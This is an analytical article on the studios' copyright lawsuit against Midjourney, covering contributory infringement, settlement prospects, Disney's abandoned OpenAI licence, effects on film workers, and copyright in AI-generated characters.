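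Other courts have applied *Cox* in different ways. In August 2026 the judge in the OpenAI cases refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory claims against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). But a contributory claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA survived. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that NVIDIA's software allegedly included scripts for downloading a particular dataset that contained the plaintiffs' books, and that the judge focused on those scripts rather than the software as a whole. The studios would need to identify something similarly specific in Midjourney's service.

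Even a complete win on this motion would leave most of the case intact. The studios' main claim is direct infringement, and their vicarious claim depends on control and profit, not intent. Midjourney has come close to conceding control. On profit, it could argue that subscribers pay the same whether or not they infringe, an argument that had already worked for Cox in a lower court. The studios would have to show that their characters attract customers, which Midjourney denies. Its answer also accepts the complaint's implausible figure of nearly 21 million subscribers, which presumably includes many people who didn't pay every month.

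### Is the case likely to settle?

The case has grown since Newhoff wrote about it. On September 4, 2025, Warner Bros. Entertainment sued Midjourney in the same court, along with DC Comics, Hanna-Barbera, Turner Entertainment and the Cartoon Network. On November 4, Kronstadt combined the two suits for all purposes, including trial, according to the court docket in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc* (2025). To settle the whole litigation, Midjourney now has to reach terms with three rival media groups, although the same law firm represents them all.

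Both sides agreed to try private mediation, and Kronstadt gave them until August 19, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025). Six days after that deadline, Midjourney filed its last brief on *Cox*. At the end of September, the two sides agreed on how Midjourney would hand over its training data. PayAuthors says Midjourney must supply the captions and metadata as well as the images and video, and a named person must swear that it has left nothing out. The studios can question that person under oath. The captions could be especially useful because they may show whether Midjourney trained its models on pictures labelled with the characters' names. Companies about to settle don't usually take on this much work, though the results could make a settlement easier by showing each side how strong its case is.

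Newhoff's first prediction was too sweeping, because Midjourney does have a defence of its training, and two federal judges have accepted a similar one for text. He was closer to right about the pictures it generates, where its defence depends on shifting responsibility to its users. In 2024 a judge allowed most of the artists' infringement claims against Midjourney to continue. In May 2026 another judge refused to dismiss the studios' suit against MiniMax and other Chinese AI companies and called the claims clearly plausible, according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* (2025). That standard is easy to meet because a judge at this stage assumes that the alleged facts are true.

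Newhoff's prediction of a settlement could still come true, though it was not a bold one, because most federal civil suits end without a trial. In his 2024 post on Udio, he had expected many AI cases to settle after the first one or two rulings if those rulings favoured copyright owners. The early rulings were split, which gave Midjourney a reason to keep fighting.

There are still good reasons for a deal. Midjourney already filters some prompts, so it could offer to block the studios' characters. It could also offer to pay to license them. It has named several insurers as interested parties, which suggests they might cover part of the cost. Insurers often prefer a known payment to the risk of a jury verdict. But if the studios insist on a ruling that the training itself was unlawful, filters and a licence fee will not be enough. Midjourney would have to give up its strongest defence, and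 other AI companies would face the same demand.

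## What does Newhoff think the lawsuit means for creators and film workers?

Newhoff calls the lawsuit a big deal on The Illusion of More, but adds that "what it means for creators in general is hard to say". The studios can afford a lawsuit that most artists cannot, and they own some of the world's best-known characters. But they are also employers who could use generative AI to make films with fewer people, so a victory might do little for a storyboard artist worried about losing work.

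Newhoff had reacted in much the same way to the New York Times's suit against OpenAI. In *Recent AI Copyright Lawsuits Are About More than Compensation for Authors* (The Illusion of More, January 2024), he called the suit arguably the strongest copyright case yet against an AI developer and expected a substantial licensing deal, but found it hard to say what any of this meant for journalism. In both cases, a large company owns the copyrights and would collect the licence fee. Whether reporters or animators received any of that money would depend on their contracts.

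### How this differs from suing a pirate site

Newhoff argues that independent filmmakers and film crews have usually benefited when studios enforced their copyrights. When a studio shuts down a pirate site, it helps independent filmmakers who could never have paid for the lawsuit and protects the income that pays crews.

Newhoff says the studios are not trying to shut AI developers down and are presumably interested in using the technology to make films "with fewer workers". The injunction that Disney and Universal want fits his first point, because a version of Midjourney that could not generate images of Shrek might be able to stay in business. It could still produce concept art and backgrounds, work that film artists are afraid of losing.

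The second part was a reasonable presumption. Disney said when it sued that it was "bullish" on AI, and the studios' complaint lists "advanced machine learning for de-aging actors" among their innovations. The studios also quote Holz's 2022 prediction that entertainment companies would turn to systems like his to save money, and that some would "try to cut artists out". They cite this to show that Midjourney targets Los Angeles's creative professionals, but Holz was predicting that entertainment companies would cut artists out.

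Tubefilter's *Let them fight* (2025), published two days after the studios sued, was blunter than Newhoff. It argued that a win might help creative people protect their intellectual property but would not stop Disney from replacing them to save money.

Most film workers have no copyright to enforce. In The Illusion of More's *Things We Don't Need*, Newhoff writes that voice actors and screenwriters for hire who took part in Federal Trade Commission discussions about AI acknowledged that they had no rights protecting them from AI, because they do not own the copyright in their work. Studio animators are generally in the same position, because US law treats the employer as the author of work that employees make for their jobs. DreamWorks employs about 750 artists and 3D animators at its Glendale campus, according to the complaint, but Universal owns the copyright in Shrek.

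Independent artists often do own their copyrights, but how much the suit helps them depends on how it ends. If the court rules that Midjourney infringes by generating images of Darth Vader, that would mostly help the owners of characters famous enough for a model to reproduce. A ruling that training requires a licence would also help little-known illustrators, although they would still have to show that Midjourney had copied their work. A settlement would set no precedent, and Midjourney could agree to block only the studios' characters. Newhoff predicts a settlement, which is a good reason to doubt that the suit will help independent artists much.

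The interests of studios and workers sometimes coincide. In February 2026, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA said it "stands with the studios" against Seedance 2.0, a video model from ByteDance, as RedShark News reported. The union objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses. Actors have some legal rights over those, so a system that imitates a film scene can violate the rights of both the actor and the studio, but a set builder has no comparable right.

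### Disney's agreement with OpenAI

On December 11, 2025, six months after suing Midjourney, Disney announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI. The Walt Disney Company said that users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would be able to make short videos with more than 200 of its characters, and that ChatGPT would produce still images of them. Disney+ would stream some of the videos. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI, build products with its models and give ChatGPT to employees. Bob Iger, then Disney's CEO, called the deal an "opportunity, not a threat", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Bob Iger says Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an 'opportunity'* (2025).

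The licence covered "animated, masked and creature characters", along with costumes, props and vehicles, but no actors' likenesses or voices. Luke Skywalker and Han Solo would appear only in animated or illustrated form. Disney presumably left the actors out because it would have needed their consent, which it did not need from the employees who had designed the characters and costumes.

Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies must either filter aggressively to avoid accidentally showing Darth Vader or make deals with the owners. He called licensing "much more of a win-win". Licensing does benefit the two companies, but Hollywood's unions were unimpressed, according to Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026).

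The agreement no longer stands. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). BusinessDay (2026) reported that they had never completed the deal and no money had changed hands. Disney may still be interested in AI, since OpenAI closed the product and Gizmodo reported that Disney would look for opportunities elsewhere. OpenAI has since planned to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

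The agreement supports Newhoff's suspicion that the studios object to unlicensed AI rather than to AI itself. But because it collapsed, it is weaker evidence against Midjourney on the fourth fair use factor. It shows that OpenAI agreed in principle to license Disney's characters, but without a completed licence it doesn't show that an AI company will pay for them. Bloomberg also reported that Disney was to receive stock warrants instead of a cash fee.

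### Midjourney's questions about the studios' own AI

Midjourney has tried to use the studios' interest in AI as a defence, asking the court to make them disclose how they use it. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to produce some of this information, but refused Midjourney's broader requests because the material was irrelevant or privileged, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

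Midjourney asked for a review of that ruling on June 29, according to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) in The Art Newspaper. The company argued that if the studios train models on other people's works, this would be "powerful evidence that the relevant industry considers such conduct to be fair use". It also accused the studios of having "unclean hands", a doctrine that lets a court refuse some kinds of relief to a plaintiff who has behaved wrongly in the same matter. David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, called Midjourney's efforts a "fishing expedition". The court had not decided the motion by July 9.

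Midjourney would need more than proof that the studios use AI, because a studio that trains a model on its own films doesn't need anyone's permission. Evidence that the studios had scraped other people's work would embarrass them and might help Midjourney, but it would not settle the fair use question, because both sides could be infringing.

The studios' interests may also differ from those of independent artists. A studio that wants to train on outside material, or to buy tools from companies that have done so, has reason to prefer winning on the claims about output to a ruling that all training needs a licence. An illustrator whose pictures were used in training but whose characters rarely appear in the output needs the ruling on training.

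### Will studios need fewer people?

Newhoff's friends in the film industry disagree about AI. Some see a chance for independent creators to make new kinds of work faster and more cheaply, while others fear job losses in every department, including writing, directing and acting. Newhoff has "no question" that AI threatens many film jobs, but he doubts that a few executives and a roomful of programmers will replace everyone else.

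A 2024 study cited by Brookings found that 75% of film companies that had adopted AI later reduced, consolidated or eliminated jobs. The figure may not apply to the whole industry, because unions representing Hollywood artists commissioned the study and the companies that adopted AI first may have been the most eager to cut costs.

In *Finding Fair Use for GAI Training is Highly Problematic*, on The Illusion of More, Newhoff gives a more hopeful example. His friend David Bolinsky, a medical illustrator, used AI to make about 96 ten-second animations for a scientific conference. He finished in weeks, when his usual tools would have taken well over a year. Bolinsky says an amateur could not have got the same results, and he sees AI as a way to do more work. That view makes sense for someone who runs his own business. A studio that saved as much time might take on more projects too, but it could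 also employ fewer animators.

Newhoff gives three reasons, all opinions about art and business, to expect limits on automated filmmaking. He thinks audiences want works that surprise them, and that making such works takes "artists, not algorithms". He isn't sure this is a rule, but he says executives who try to predict what the market wants usually get unimpressive results.

His second reason is historical. After the old studio contract system ended, young directors, including George Lucas, had a period of unusual independence. In Newhoff's view, *Star Wars* cut that period short in 1977 by showing that a franchise could be worth far more than a single film. Business graduates arrived in Hollywood, and executives have tried ever since to make more product with less labour. He sees AI as their latest opportunity to do so and expects them to overreach again.

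This history is in tension with the claim about surprise, because franchises sell familiar characters. The studios note in their complaint that all 36 films in the Marvel Cinematic Universe opened at number one in the United States. Opening weekends measure anticipation more than enjoyment, but they suggest audiences will pay for something they already know.

Newhoff's third reason is Robert Downey Jr.'s performance in the first *Iron Man* (2008). He says the film owed much of its success to Downey and prepared the way for the Marvel films that followed. He warns that films without human artists could become "slop-flops". His view of Downey's importance is plausible, though it can't be tested. It is more persuasive about starting a franchise than about continuing one, since later sequels can rely on the audience that the first film won.

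Newhoff also uses the complaint to suggest which kinds of films AI might make. He writes that only one of the infringing images depicts a natural person, Mark Hamill as Luke Skywalker, and that the rest show masked characters or ones that artists originally drew or made on a computer. This count is probably too low. The complaint also includes Loki and Drax, whom actors play without masks, and a Reddit user's picture of "Deadpool and Wolverine hanging out", which Tubefilter describes as featuring a shirtless Wolverine. Newhoff may have counted these characters as drawings because they began in comics, even though actors now play them.

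Newhoff is broadly right that the images in the complaint show few human faces, and he takes this to show which franchise material a studio could produce without building a set or filming an actor. Disney's agreement with OpenAI covered almost exactly that category. But the studios chose the images, and they had good reason to avoid actors' faces, which they don't own, so the shortage of faces is poor evidence of what Midjourney can draw.

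People have since made whole films this way. The Nerve reviewed two features, each made in weeks for under $500,000, without human screenwriters, camera crews, designers or performers. One of them, the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets*, reportedly cost less than $2,000 and screened at the Tribeca festival. The reviewer thought neither deserved three stars. That supports Newhoff's view of their quality, but a film that costs $2,000 can pay for itself with few viewers.

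Established filmmakers are using AI more selectively. Steven Soderbergh used it to make surreal images for a documentary about John Lennon and Yoko Ono, and said it needs "very close human supervision", according to Salon (2026). Newhoff hopes lawsuits like this one will encourage this kind of use. He would prefer no generative AI at all, because he thinks it does more harm than good, but he accepts that it is here to stay.

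### Who owns a character that AI designs?

Newhoff's firmest argument for a limit is legal. Under the human authorship requirement, US copyright protects only expression made by a human, so a studio that relies heavily on AI may end up with material that anyone can copy.

The Copyright Office reaffirmed the rule in a January 2025 report. In a passage quoted by The Illusion of More, it said that using AI to assist an author does not affect protection, but "if content is entirely generated by AI, it cannot be protected by copyright". The Office also concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the result. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the Office's refusal to register a picture that Stephen Thaler said his AI system had made by itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later.

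Suppose a studio employee needs a new character for an animated film, types "elderly heron in a yellow raincoat who keeps a lighthouse" into an AI image generator, and picks one of the four pictures it produces. The studio has no copyright in that picture, because the generator determined how the heron looks. A rival could put it on a T-shirt without infringing copyright, though trademark law might give the studio some protection once the public associated the heron with its films.

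If one of the studio's artists then redesigns the heron's face and coat, and a writer gives him a name, a temper and a history, copyright can protect what they added. The rival could still use the original picture but not those additions. Similarly, a film that includes AI-generated video can still have a protected script and editing. *From South Park to Sora*, an article from a University of Miami law review, treats AI-generated video as simply ineligible for copyright, which is right only for the raw output.

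If a second studio that has never seen the first heron types a similar prompt into the same system and gets a similar bird, it does not infringe, because independent creation is not copying. Newhoff thinks such coincidences may become more common when creators use the same product. They could also make real copying harder to prove, since a close resemblance would be weaker evidence that one studio had seen the other's work.

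The rule matters less for old characters. If Disney used AI to make a new picture of Darth Vader, its existing copyright would still stop others from copying Vader, even if the new background had no protection. Newhoff recognises this, saying the concern applies "with greater force to newer characters". Studios therefore have a stronger legal reason to keep hiring people to invent characters than to draw ones they already own.

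The rule also does little for crews. A studio could keep its writers, director and editor, generate the sets and crowds, and still own a valuable copyright in the film. It would lose protection for the generated scenery by itself, but that would probably matter less to the studio than not having to build sets.
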